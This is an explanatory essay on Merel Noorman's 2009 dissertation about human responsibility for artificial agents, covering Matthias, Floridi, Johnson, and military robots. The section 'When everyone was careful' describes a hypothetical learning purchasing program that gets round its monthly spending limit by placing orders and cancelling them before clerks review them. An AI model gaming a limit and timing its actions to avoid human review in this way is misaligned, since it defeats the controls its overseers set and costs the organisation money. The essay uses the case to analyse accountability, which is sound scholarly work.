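# Merel Noorman's dissertation "Mind the Gap" (2009): artificial agents and human responsibility

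## The debate about artificial agents and responsibility before 2009

Merel Noorman received a doctorate from Maastricht University on 23 January 2009 for the thesis *Mind the Gap: A Critique of Human/Technology Analogies in Artificial Agents Discourse*. An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that people describe as acting on its own or on someone's behalf. The analogies are descriptions of such machines in words made for people, such as "agent" and "autonomous". By then, some philosophers had concluded that these machines were slipping out of human control, and others wanted to treat the machines themselves as moral agents. This left it unclear what responsibility would remain with the people who build and use them.

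### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

Most philosophers accept three conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome. Noorman later set them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have causally contributed to the outcome and had some control over it. They must have been able to know and consider the action's possible consequences. They must also have acted freely, since we usually excuse people who had no other choice.

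Computers make it harder to establish who caused a harm, what they knew and how freely they acted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman gives the Therac-25 as a classic case. This computer-controlled radiation machine massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because each person's mistake might not have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One operator also didn't know that a patient was at risk. She had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she ignored them and failed to notice an overdose setting. Software can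 also limit people's freedom to decide. Officials who once chose whether to give a speeding driver a ticket or a warning have lost much of that discretion to software, and responsibility has moved to the managers and computer experts who turn the rules into code.

These conditions mostly come up when people look for someone to blame after the event. But "responsibility" also covers duties that hold beforehand, and the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn complained in 2001 that his profession neglected them. In his example, a programmer had to write code that moved an X-ray device up and down a pole. The programmer solved the puzzle but never considered that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still underneath, and the patient was crushed. If responsibility means only blame, everyone involved has a reason to say that they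 were too far removed from the harm or did only a small part of the work. A duty to foresee harm applies to the programmer whether or not anyone later assigns blame. The 2006 version of the encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports a similar worry that writers often confused responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and lost sight of answerability, the duty to explain oneself.

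### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, of the computing centre at the University of Kassel, gave the debate its best-known term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap exists when a learning machine causes harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias holds that it is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had control. The manufacturer specifies how the device behaves, and an operator who knows the specification can control the device and so accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect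 candles to do that. Matthias also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, the technician is not to blame and society bears the loss.

Learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an office tower with lifts that learn the building's traffic patterns, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters in use, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented this wait. Better engineering could not have removed such errors in advance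 either. Lifts that have to adapt to a week-long conference on one floor, and then to its end, must keep experimenting while people ride in them, and some of the experiments will go badly. Even a proof that waiting times approach an optimum in the long run doesn't rule out long individual waits.

Matthias sees this as a late stage in programmers' gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect and explain all of it. An expert system still stores its rules as readable symbols, but the programmer no longer dictates the order in which the system applies them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so the designer can find out what it has learned only by testing its behaviour. With reinforcement learning, the network keeps changing during use, so the tests go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces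 the code, and the designer may never understand it. A program that roams the internet, or a robot in somebody's flat, acts where its maker can't see it.

Matthias argues that society can't avoid the problem by refusing to use such machines or by putting a human expert in charge of each one. Some tasks are too complex for fixed programs, and a system that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote rural area is there because no senior pathologist is available to check it. He concludes that society must either blame people for things they could not control, which is unjust, or accept that nobody is to blame for a growing class of harms.

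The weak step in Matthias's argument seems to be the move from unpredictable details to blameless makers. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as "a different point" and adds that no safer design may have been available. It is arguably the main point, because a company that sells a product knowing it will make errors has made a choice about risk, even if it cannot foresee the particular failure. The company still has duties to test, to warn and to limit where the lift may experiment, even though it no longer controls what the lift does. Matthias does establish the narrower claim that, for some individual failures, no one will have known or controlled enough to deserve blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, later went further and called the concept of a responsibility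 gap incoherent, arguing that the core issue is gaps in control.

### Accountable machines, or machines with people behind them

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), also thought that human culprits would often be hard to find, but they responded by widening the class of moral agents. They dropped free will, mental states and responsibility from the requirements. On their account, an agent is interactive (it responds to stimuli by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, and it is a good one as long as those actions respect some threshold. For an email filter, the threshold might be a maximum share of messages wrongly blocked.

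Whether something counts as an agent depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. An example is the noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position on the board, with coloured beads inside that stood for possible moves. Michie drew a bead at random to choose each move and added or removed beads after every game, until the machine stopped losing. The machine is an agent to someone who watches only a series of games, because they see it change its own way of playing, but not to someone who can look inside the boxes and see a fixed procedure for moving beads.

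Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for the good or evil it is the source of, but this does not make it deserving of praise or blame. They compare artificial agents with dogs. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life, and another dog may wreck the furniture. People train or correct dogs as the source of such acts without thinking them morally responsible. In the same way, people could modify or delete a harmful program without first finding a guilty programmer. Floridi and Sanders regard this as an advantage because it relieves the pressure to assign responsibility "at any cost".

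The comparison with a dog is awkward, though, because a dog that bites usually has an owner, and people who correct the dog also expect something of the owner. *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) makes a similar reply using Floridi and Sanders's own method, separating the user's view of a program from the designer's. From the designer's view, a program that runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify is clearly different from a human being, so the program is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

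Deborah Johnson, a philosopher at the University of Virginia with whom Noorman later worked, gave a more general answer in *Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents* (2006). On the traditional account, an action requires an agent whose mental states include an intending to act. Those states must cause outward behaviour that affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers can meet all of these conditions except having mental states and intending to act. Intending matters most to her because it involves freedom. Two men may each have a gun within reach and identical beliefs and desires about a woman, yet only one picks up the gun and fires. Johnson attributes the difference to that man's free choice.

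Johnson argues that we can't know whether an unpredictable learning program is free in this way, because we can't know whether its unpredictability resembles ours in the morally relevant respect. She nevertheless concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents, which doesn't follow from our not knowing.

The rest of Johnson's argument does not depend on it. Designers build a machine to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users set it going for their own purposes. The machine is therefore never neutral in the way a stone is, so Johnson calls it a moral entity. When a landmine kills a child years after a battle, nobody intended that death or was controlling the mine, but the designer's intentions explain why it exploded and the soldiers' intentions explain why it was there. Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers,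 infects them, and learns better methods as it goes. In time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks her analysis still applies, because the program learns in the way its designer arranged, and people who release something they do not fully understand are "engaging in risky behavior".

Johnson's analysis works well as an answer to Matthias. He thinks that not knowing what a machine will do removes the ground for blame, while she treats it as a reason for designers and users to take care. Her analysis gives no way to divide the blame among them, however, and would have been little help to the investigators of the Therac-25.

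Johnson thinks it is "dangerous" to attribute independent moral agency to computers, because this disconnects their behaviour from the people who create and deploy them. She also thinks it encourages the belief that technology develops by its own logic, which discourages people from intervening. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman cites her dissertation for the related point that such talk postpones the question of who must account for the conditions under which artificial agents may operate.

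### Two meanings of autonomy

The debate was difficult partly because the parties meant different things by "autonomy". In moral philosophy it means a person's capacity to choose freely and act on their own reasons, while in engineering it means a system's ability to carry out complex tasks for some time without direct human control. Willem Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy*, suggested that the two meanings diverged over the history of robotics, as a technical interpretation arose that concerned the independent performance of tasks. Philosophers were interested in the capacity to choose one's own goals. As a result, according to Haselager, philosophers and roboticists cannot have a straightforward debate about whether a given robot or animal is autonomous.

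Haselager hoped to narrow the distance by asking what makes a goal one's own, and proposed that goals belong to a system that continually tries to keep its body stable. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the furniture has a lot of autonomy in the engineering sense, but the clean floor seems to be only the householder's goal.

People easily confuse the engineering sense of autonomy with the moral one. John Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot could be a moral agent if it had significant autonomy, appeared to act intentionally and occupied a position of responsibility, as a nurse does. By autonomy he meant only that no other agent directly controlled the robot while it worked. Without the other two conditions, Johnson's landmine would come close to qualifying. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) later described mixing the two senses as a confusion of fact and norm, since "autonomy"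 in technical work describes how a machine functions, while in human life it has a normative meaning. This doesn't rule out moral autonomy in machines, but a robot's ability to work all day unsupervised is not evidence of it.

### How machines come to appear as agents

Noorman came to these questions after studying artificial intelligence and science and technology studies (STS) in Amsterdam and Edinburgh, according to an author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. STS examines how social choices shape science and technology, and how these in turn shape society. Noorman's thesis appears on the website of the Dutch graduate school for STS.

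Interpretive flexibility, an idea from STS that Wiebe Bijker and colleagues discussed in 1987, bears directly on responsibility. The same artefact can mean and do different things for different groups. For example, some countries have introduced a lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The authorities see it as a way to keep drunk drivers off the road, but some drivers treated it as an obstacle and got round an early version with an air pump. Designers therefore cannot foresee every use of what they make, and an investigator can't work out who did what from the design alone. Johnson draws on the same field when she insists that a computer is part of a sociotechnical system, a combination of people, organisations and machines that together perform a task, and discussing the computer by itself hides the rest of that system.

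Lucy Suchman, a researcher in science studies at Lancaster University, examined the language people use to present machines as agents. In *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, she drew on the historian of science Donna Haraway's idea that all language is figurative, even the most technical or mathematical, to study how people talk about software agents. One such figure is the program as a personal assistant who runs errands while its employer stays at home. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman took agency to mean "the capacity for action" and left what that involves open to investigation. She was interested in how people and machines come to look alike or different in practice, and in what follows from it, rather than in whether a machine really is like a person.

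This approach suggests some questions to ask before agreeing that nobody is responsible: who first described the lift as having "learned" to leave people waiting, who chose the waiting times it was meant to reduce, and who would have had to pay if everyone had called it a badly tested lift. The answers won't settle whom the executive on the 34th floor should sue.

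## What the dissertation argues, 2008–2009

In the thesis, Noorman asks questions of this kind about a whole field of research. R. de Wilde and J. Spruyt supervised the work, which Noorman defended at Maastricht's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. Wiebe Bijker, who had written about interpretive flexibility in the 1980s, was one of the examiners.

The "gap" in the title probably means the difference between people and machines rather than Matthias's responsibility gap. Maastricht University's *Academic Ceremonies January 2009* (2009) includes a summary of the thesis that is about metaphors for technology and doesn't mention responsibility. According to the summary, good technology depends as much on attention to the differences between people and computers as on exploring the similarities. "Mind the gap" would then mean keeping the differences in view while comparing the two. Bijker (2023),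 in *Curriculum Vitae and publication lists*, gives an autumn 2008 date and a slightly different subtitle, "Reflections on human/technology analogies in research on artificial agents", which suggests the same meaning. The thesis does bear on responsibility, as Noorman's later citations of it show, but through the language people use about machines.

### The digital butler

Researchers who develop clever programs and humanlike robots often compare them with people, for example by describing the computer as a "digital butler". According to Maastricht University's summary of the thesis, these comparisons help researchers form ideas about how the machines relate, or should relate, to their users. The article *Intelligent agency* uses the same image for a program that would act in a person's place in cyberspace, and describes such programs as the key figure in promises of unlimited agency, power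 and control.

Noorman objects that a metaphor clarifies some aspects of a technology and obscures many others. The butler metaphor, for example, explains delegation well, because the user states a wish and the program works out the steps while the user does something else. It also gives the designer useful ideas, such as making the program remember the user's preferences and not interrupt too often. But a butler works for the household that pays the wages, while a shopping program may come from a company that earns a commission on every sale. A butler who received a bill for 800 dinners instead of eight would also realise that something had gone wrong, which a program might not. The metaphor also leaves out the people who write, correct and maintain the program.

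People in different contexts also interpret the same metaphor differently. An engineer who calls a program a butler may mean only that it accepts general instructions, while a customer may expect loyalty and discretion. The customer may then trust the program with a credit card, although the engineer never promised either quality. Noorman argues that promising pictures of a future with clever machines rest on many implicit choices. The picture of the butler, for instance, seems to assume that people would rather have someone else do their shopping and that they will let a program learn their habits.

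The summary calls such comparisons "no innocent pastime", which implies that they affect what people do. A case in Noorman's entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers some support for this, though the words might just be harmless shorthand. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that it had mistaken for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but they did not dispute the cruiser's identification because their captains thought that its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave the crew information that they lacked. An officer on one of the other ships later said, "We called her Robocruiser". The nickname probably expressed the officers' confidence rather than caused it, so the case isn't evidence that the comparison led to the deaths. But it shows that people's beliefs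 about what a machine can do affect whether they intervene, and a flattering comparison can encourage such beliefs.

Noorman's criticism also applies to plainer descriptions. Calling a learning program a "tool" hides how it changes during use, the change that worried Matthias. Since every description leaves something out, the practical lesson is presumably to keep making comparisons but ask what each one omits before relying on it.

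### Limits to the autonomy of agents

Noorman looked more closely at the word "autonomy" in "Limits to the Autonomy of Agents", a chapter in *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy*, edited by Briggle, Waelbers and Brey (2008). Writers on computing often suggested that artificial agents would come ever closer to people in autonomy, and this had revived the debate about whether computers could be moral agents. The suggestion seems to rest on the idea of a single scale of autonomy, with simple machines at the bottom, people near the top, and engineers steadily moving the machines up.

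Noorman argues instead that autonomy is a context-dependent notion, which people use to understand, describe and organise the world. The chapter analyses two conceptions of autonomy, from which Noorman argues that artificial agents' autonomy has several limits, which vary with the conceptual framework and the social context. Levelling, meaning the treatment of humans and machines as the same kind of thing with respect to autonomy, therefore results from choices about how things ought to be, and is not an inevitable result of building more intelligent machines.

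The engineering and moral senses of autonomy can illustrate the argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman cites her thesis for the engineering sense and adds that the system's surroundings may be unpredictable. This kind of autonomy is limited by the difficulty of the task, the variety of the surroundings and the time before a person has to step in, all of which engineers can work on. The entry mentions different limits on people's autonomy, such as manipulation, peer pressure and addiction. Someone with a gambling addiction may run a complicated business without help for years, and so be very autonomous in the engineering sense, while having little autonomy over the gambling that is ruining them.

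The engineering and moral senses of autonomy differ even more over where goals come from. Engineers have to give a robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a goal so that they can tell whether it has succeeded, but a person who got every goal from somebody else would hardly be autonomous in the moral sense. Robots could therefore improve for decades by the engineering standard without coming closer to the moral one. Anyone who says robots have become as autonomous as people must already have decided that the engineering standard is the one that matters.

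One might object that this makes too much of choice, because what a machine can do is a matter of fact. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. James Moor, who classified machines by their ethical abilities in 2006, thought it an empirical question whether a machine could ever make and justify ethical judgements much as people do. If such a machine existed, people who refused to treat it as a moral agent would owe it, or at least each other, a better reason than that they chose not to.

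Noorman's conclusion survives this in a somewhat weaker form. We can measure which capacities a machine has, but not which ones ought to count, and philosophers don't agree on what makes even humans autonomous. Similarly, a country chooses its voting age and could reasonably pick 16 or 18, but facts about children rule out three.

Showing that levelling is optional also doesn't show that it would be the wrong choice, so an opponent still has to explain what would be bad about it. In a 2018 argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joanna Bryson defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. She accepts that a society might treat some computers this way, for example as a shortcut to working out how to distribute responsibility. But she opposes building machines that compete with people for moral agency because she sees no coherent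 reason to do it.

### Who answers for the conditions of use

Noorman argues that talk of independent moral agents postpones the question of who is responsible for the conditions under which people let such machines operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the thesis for this point at the end of a passage on Johnson's similar objection.

Floridi and Sanders propose modifying or deleting a harmful program without first finding a guilty programmer. "Postpones" is a fair word for what happens under this proposal, because people still have to notice the harm, have the authority to switch the program off, pay for the damage and decide whether a replacement may run. Calling the program accountable doesn't assign these jobs to anyone in particular.

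Floridi and Sanders could answer that it is sometimes sensible to postpone the question of responsibility. A hospital should stop a faulty machine before its managers argue about who is to blame. Noorman's point is strongest when that argument never takes place. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studied accountability in computing in the 1990s, gave reasons to expect this when she identified four barriers to accountability. Many people contribute to a system, so each can point to the others. People accept bugs as an inherent part of large programs. They find it convenient to blame the computer. And companies claim ownership of their software while using licence agreements to disclaim accountability for its quality. Officially recognising computers as moral agents would probably make blaming them more respectable.

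Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach wanted to build computers that could reason about the moral significance of their own behaviour. But they acknowledged in 2012 that focusing only on giving robots this ability, and not on the sociotechnical systems around them, might cause further confusion about how responsibility is distributed.

### A purchasing program that overspends

An invented example shows how the description can matter. Suppose a hospital uses a program that forecasts demand and prices for its supplies and orders them without asking anyone. One weekend it forecasts a shortage of surgical gloves and places 36 orders of €5,000 each. The hospital now owes €180,000, against a monthly glove budget of €20,000. On Monday a manager explains that "the agent decided to stock up".

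As a short account of the program's behaviour, this is acceptable. But suppose that an inquiry then asks who set the program's limits, who approved its use and who was watching it, and learns the following:

- The finance director had limited each order to €5,000 but had set no limit on the total.
- The head of purchasing had let the program place orders without confirmation after seeing one demonstration by the software company.
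- A clerk received an alert for every order but did not work at weekends, and the head of purchasing had not arranged for anyone else to read the alerts.
- The software company knew that its forecasts were unreliable for products with few suppliers, but it had not told the hospital.

A person could have done each of these things differently, and the hospital can fix most of them before the next weekend. "The agent decided" directs attention only to the program, so the obvious remedy is to adjust or remove it. The two accounts are compatible, and an engineer who wants to correct the forecast may find it useful to ask what the agent was "trying" to do. But if the hospital's managers accept "the agent decided" as the whole explanation, nobody will have to say why there was no limit on the total.

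The inquiry should also avoid the opposite mistake of blaming whichever person was closest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the responsibility for an accident despite having had little or no control over the system. Here that person is likely to be the clerk, because the alerts went to the clerk's inbox. But the clerk had no say over the spending limits or the weekend rota.

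### When everyone was careful

The example so far is easy for Noorman because several people had been careless. Now suppose the finance director had set a monthly limit, the head of purchasing had tested the program for six months, clerks were on duty at weekends, and the software company had disclosed every fault it knew of. But the program keeps learning during use, and it starts to exploit the fact that cancelled orders don't count towards the monthly limit. It places large orders early in the day and cancels most of them before the clerks review the remaining orders in the evening. Nobody has seen a purchasing program behave like this before. Then a supplier's cancellation system fails, and the hospital owes €180,000 again.

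The argument about levelling doesn't help identify who is to blame here. People may have chosen to describe the program as autonomous, but it doesn't follow that any of them controlled these orders or could reasonably have known about them, as blame requires. If the hospital had never called the program an "agent", the finance director would have known no more about the cancelled orders. Matthias's argument doesn't depend on treating machines like people either. His example of a lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor still works when the lift is described in purely technical terms. Noorman's case against levelling is strong against the idea that technical progress will turn machines into moral agents, but it doesn't refute Matthias.

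The best reply on Noorman's behalf is that people remain answerable for permitting and arranging the machine's use. The hospital's managers controlled whether a program that keeps learning could spend the hospital's money without confirmation, and how much it could commit at once, even though they did not control the glove orders. They knew that the program would make mistakes, though not that it would make this one, and they were free to refuse it. So all the usual conditions of responsibility can hold for the decision to use the program on these terms. Nissenbaum's distinction between liability and accountability also helps. Once an inquiry finds someone liable, everyone else may be excused, but accountability applies to everyone involved, so the hospital can require each of them to explain what they did and to do better.

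The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made a similar argument in their 2018 account of meaningful human control, which requires that people can trace an outcome back to earlier human decisions. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the accident, but earlier decided to drink too much. The comparison is only partly reassuring for the hospital, because the driver's earlier decision was a bad one, while people tracing the glove orders back to the managers will find that they decided carefully and did nothing wrong.

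What counts as careful also changes with experience. In 1990 Friedman discussed a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, on the internet. It spread much faster than the programmer had expected. Such programs were relatively new, and Friedman asked whether a programmer who truly hadn't anticipated the consequences had been negligent. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse now. Similarly, once the first hospital has published an account of the cancelled orders, a second hospital that lets the same thing happen can't plead ignorance. Blameless failures of any one kind therefore become rarer, but only if people investigate and report the early ones. Meanwhile, programs that keep learning can go wrong in new ways.

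This solves only part of Matthias's problem. Some individual harms will still occur for which nobody deserves blame, however thoroughly people examine the arrangements. That is tolerable when the harm is a storeroom full of gloves, because the hospital can bear the loss or arrange in advance for an insurer or the software company to share it. If the program had instead failed to order a drug and a patient had died, the family might well want to know who was at fault, and an honest inquiry might find that nobody was. The managers would still owe the family an explanation and a change in how the hospital uses the program, and the hospital would probably owe them compensation. Matthias leaves out these obligations when he presents the choice as one between unjust blame and no blame.

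## From the dissertation to military robots, 2010–2014

After the doctorate, Noorman turned to how people come to have such obligations. Much of this work was with Deborah Johnson, on a project about artificial agents. The US National Science Foundation funded the project, and military robots became its main case.

The thesis's criticism of metaphors carried over almost unchanged. Johnson and Noorman's chapter "Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency", in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), cites the thesis for the point that thinking of programs "as if" they were agents helps people to understand and design them. Johnson and Noorman repeat the thesis's warning about what metaphors hide. They also warn that a comparison can make people believe they understand a machine when they hardly understand what it is being compared to, such as human consciousness.

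The idea that autonomy depends on context also became practical advice about how to describe machines. The main addition seems to be the idea of responsibility practices, the established ways people assign duties, demand explanations and hold one another to account. In the thesis, Noorman had asked who answers for the conditions under which artificial agents operate. Studying responsibility practices is a way to find out how a particular organisation settles that question.

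### What counts as the machine

Johnson and Noorman's chapter begins with Johnson's refrigerator. It keeps its temperature steady "on its own", so one might call it an autonomous agent that acts on her behalf. But it works only while it is connected to the power grid, the electricity company's employees come to work and Johnson pays the bill. It would also be of little use if shops didn't sell food that needs cooling. People have agreed to call only the box of metal and plastic "the refrigerator". This is convenient for anyone who wants to buy or move one, but it makes the rest of the system easy to forget.

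The same thing happens with an aircraft's automatic pilot, which does many of a human pilot's tasks. Most automatic pilots take control only when somebody flips a switch, but engineers could build one that takes over on a signal from another part of the aircraft or from a person on the ground. Calling the automatic pilot an agent singles out one component and leaves out the people who chose when it should take over.

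Human pilots also need an aircraft, fuel and air traffic control to fly, and Johnson and Noorman acknowledge that pilots function only as part of a larger system. Dependence on other things therefore doesn't separate machines from people. Johnson and Noorman look for the difference in what people mean by "agency".

### Three kinds of agency

People sometimes call a thing an agent because it makes a difference to what happens. Johnson and Noorman call this causal efficacy. Sanitation systems help people live longer, mobile phones change family relationships, and landmines kill. Artefacts are moral agents in this sense, but only in that they affect morally important outcomes. Describing them this way can remind designers that their products are not neutral. But a flood also affects such outcomes, so this kind of agency doesn't help much in deciding who should be held responsible for them.

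An agent can also be someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does. The sociologist Bruno Latour described machines this way in 1992, when he analysed an automatic door-closer as a replacement for a porter. On this view, a hospital machine that keeps a patient breathing acts for the people who put it there. A landmine acts for those who laid it, and Johnson and Noorman say one might even think of it as an immoral agent. They regard this way of speaking as a useful metaphor because it draws attention to the intentions people build into a design.

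The third kind of agency is autonomy, the ability to think, decide and intend, and act accordingly. Johnson and Noorman argue that morality depends on it, because there is no point in telling a being what it ought to do if it cannot choose. Autonomy also brings a status that includes rights as well as responsibilities. They distinguish this from autonomy in the engineering sense, and object to treating a program's ability to run unsupervised as grounds for giving it the moral status of a person.

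Philip Brey, another contributor to the book, objected to calling artefacts agents at all. He thought this would damage our moral image of human beings and blur the difference between explaining an action by someone's reasons and explaining an event by its causes. But Johnson and Noorman accepted the word whenever it refers to causal efficacy or to acting for someone. Their position is more practical, because engineers are unlikely to give up the word "agent", but readers must keep track of which meaning is intended.

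### The traffic light and the police officer

Johnson and Noorman deny that a traffic light is morally the same as the police officer it replaces, even though both signal drivers when to stop on behalf of the authorities that put them there. They argue that people who delegate a task to another person usually pass on responsibility as well, but people who delegate it to a machine pass on only the task.

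Their example of a literary agent illustrates the difference. An author authorises the agent to find a publisher and negotiate a contract. Nobody can specify every move in advance, so the agent must use judgement, and can go back to the author to discuss whether the aims still make sense. Afterwards the author can ask the agent to explain what happened, and praise or blame may follow. By contrast, if a clock's hands start to run backwards, people say it is malfunctioning and blame its maker, but they don't seriously call the clock irresponsible.

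Suppose two cars collide at a crossing because both drivers had a signal to go. If an officer waved them both on, investigators can ask what the officer saw and why they gave those signals. If a traffic light showed green to both drivers, investigators will have to question the engineers who programmed it, the contractor who maintained it and the authority that approved it. The officer and the light do the same job, and the crash is the same, but different people have to explain it.

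Johnson and Noorman accept that the status of people and things can change, but they defend the current custom on practical grounds. People who expect to be held to account behave differently, so anyone who wants better machines has a reason to hold their designers and users responsible. This is a good reason not to blame traffic lights, but it doesn't show that no machine could ever be responsible, and it would carry less weight against a robot that changed its behaviour in response to praise and blame.

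Johnson and Noorman also claim that people let a machine's behaviour vary only when they are indifferent to the variation, as with a clock that is a few milliseconds out. This looks too strong, even for 2014. The same chapter describes programs that learn their users' preferences and negotiate with other programs, and a user presumably cares how the negotiation turns out. Such a program has some of the literary agent's freedom but can't answer for how it uses that freedom. Somebody else has to, and the distinction between delegating tasks and delegating responsibility doesn't settle who.

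### Inside the black box

Noorman and Johnson (2014), in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, argue that people often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box, known only by what goes in and what comes out, because they use the word "autonomy" metaphorically. Somebody who hears that a drone is autonomous may imagine a soldier who decides alone whom to shoot, and then wonder whom to blame for that decision. Noorman and Johnson instead examine how the people who design and develop robots understand autonomy and "make" it, and conclude that this significantly changes the questions about responsibility.

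Official documents of the time did not agree on what the word meant. In a popular article, Reason's *Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check*, Johnson compares three reports from the US Department of Defense:

- A 2012 report described autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing.
- A 2011 report reserved the word for systems whose designers and operators don't specify every step in advance.
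- A 2009 report suggested that people and autonomous machines pass information back and forth, which makes the machine something like a partner.

Each definition suggests a different line of inquiry after an accident. Under the 2012 definition, an investigator would want to know who set the boundaries. Under the 2011 definition, it would matter more who tested the system and judged that it would choose acceptable steps. Under the 2009 definition, the investigator would have to find out what information the people and the machine had exchanged. Asking whether the machine had made a free choice would not help in any of these cases.

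Johnson suggests thinking about tasks instead. In one possible drone mission, people decide where to send the drone, and it flies there and sends back images. People then decide whether there is a suitable target, whether there is enough evidence that no civilians are nearby, and whether to attack. If they choose to attack, the drone carries out the attack. Designers could give the machine more of these tasks, or in principle all of them. Even then, Johnson points out, people would have decided to hand over the tasks, set the limits on the machine's decisions and judged it reliable enough to use.

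A list of the tasks a machine can do by itself is much more informative than the single label "autonomous". The military called some drones autonomous because they could already take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it by themselves, but this is very different from choosing targets in combat.

The list also shows that opening the black box, though it reveals people, can bring back the problem of many hands, a difficulty that Johnson passes over rather quickly. Suppose that a drone kills civilians after an officer judged that none were present. An inquiry can start with the officer and the images. If software made that judgement instead, the inquiry has to go back to the people who trained, tested and approved it, perhaps years earlier and in several organisations.

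### How the US armed forces renegotiated responsibility

In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman (2013) argues that continuing negotiations between those involved determine the extent to which people are responsible for a robot's behaviour. They negotiate what the technology should do and mean, how to interpret responsibility, and whom to assign it to. "Negotiation" here evidently covers both formal bargaining and the everyday process of working out who does what.

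The article's main case is the introduction of unmanned aircraft, particularly in the US armed forces. Pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and military decision-making changed. New procedures and protocols followed, and the people involved had to work out again who was responsible for what. The public argued about the ethics of drone warfare, and the United States was still developing laws and policies for it.

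Responsibility practices in the military are partly formal and partly informal. Soldiers learn to follow orders by living among other soldiers, but military codes also require it, and military courts have refined those codes over time. In *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, Johnson and Noorman (2014) describe how this works for a soldier who presses a button to deploy a drone. Orders tell the soldier in which circumstances to press it. Training and military culture reinforce the orders, and the soldier knows the penalties for failure and has seen others held responsible. The equipment can also make these duties easier or harder to fulfil. For instance, if the soldier must check for civilians but the screen is too blurred to show them, the armed forces have assigned a duty that the soldier can't carry out.

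Noorman's argument works well against the idea that technology by itself will end human responsibility. But an arrangement can be negotiated and still be unfair. Generals and manufacturers presumably have more influence than the soldier at the screen, and they may settle on rules under which the soldier takes the blame for whatever goes wrong. Criticising such rules still requires the traditional conditions of control, knowledge and freedom.

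### Tasks, duties and practices

In *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, published in the journal *Military Review* in May 2014, Johnson and Noorman described responsibility as a set of practices built on a distribution of tasks. This suggests first dividing the tasks between people and machines, then giving people duties that fit the division, and finally creating practices that support both.

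Johnson and Noorman recommend thinking about responsibility while designers are still dividing tasks, since early choices can rule out some arrangements later. In a self-driving car, the machine takes over the steering, but people still maintain the software and decide where to go. Designers can include a device that records what the car and the people in it do, which helps determine who is responsible after an accident. Johnson and Noorman admit that early planning is difficult because nobody knows what the finished technology will look like or how people will use it.

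People acquire duties even for the tasks that the machine performs. With self-driving cars, these duties fall on the manufacturers, the owners who put the cars on the road and the authorities that license them. Engineers have to test a robot that brings remote medical care to hospital patients, and the hospital has to train its staff and check, before buying the robot, that it fits in with other procedures.

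Johnson and Noorman therefore want anyone who describes a machine as autonomous to explain what it can do and in which circumstances. A drone may fly between set points unaided in normal conditions but need an operator when something unusual happens. The operator can take over safely only if they have been monitoring the aircraft throughout. A general who has heard only that the drone is autonomous might give the operator three other jobs.

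Practices then help ensure that people carry out these duties. People learn what others expect of them from job descriptions and training, colleagues and managers notice failures, and courts and insurers give companies a reason to care whether the duties are met. The fuller version of the recommendations in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014) cites both of the earlier articles on military robots, which are relevant because armed forces have unusually elaborate practices of this kind.

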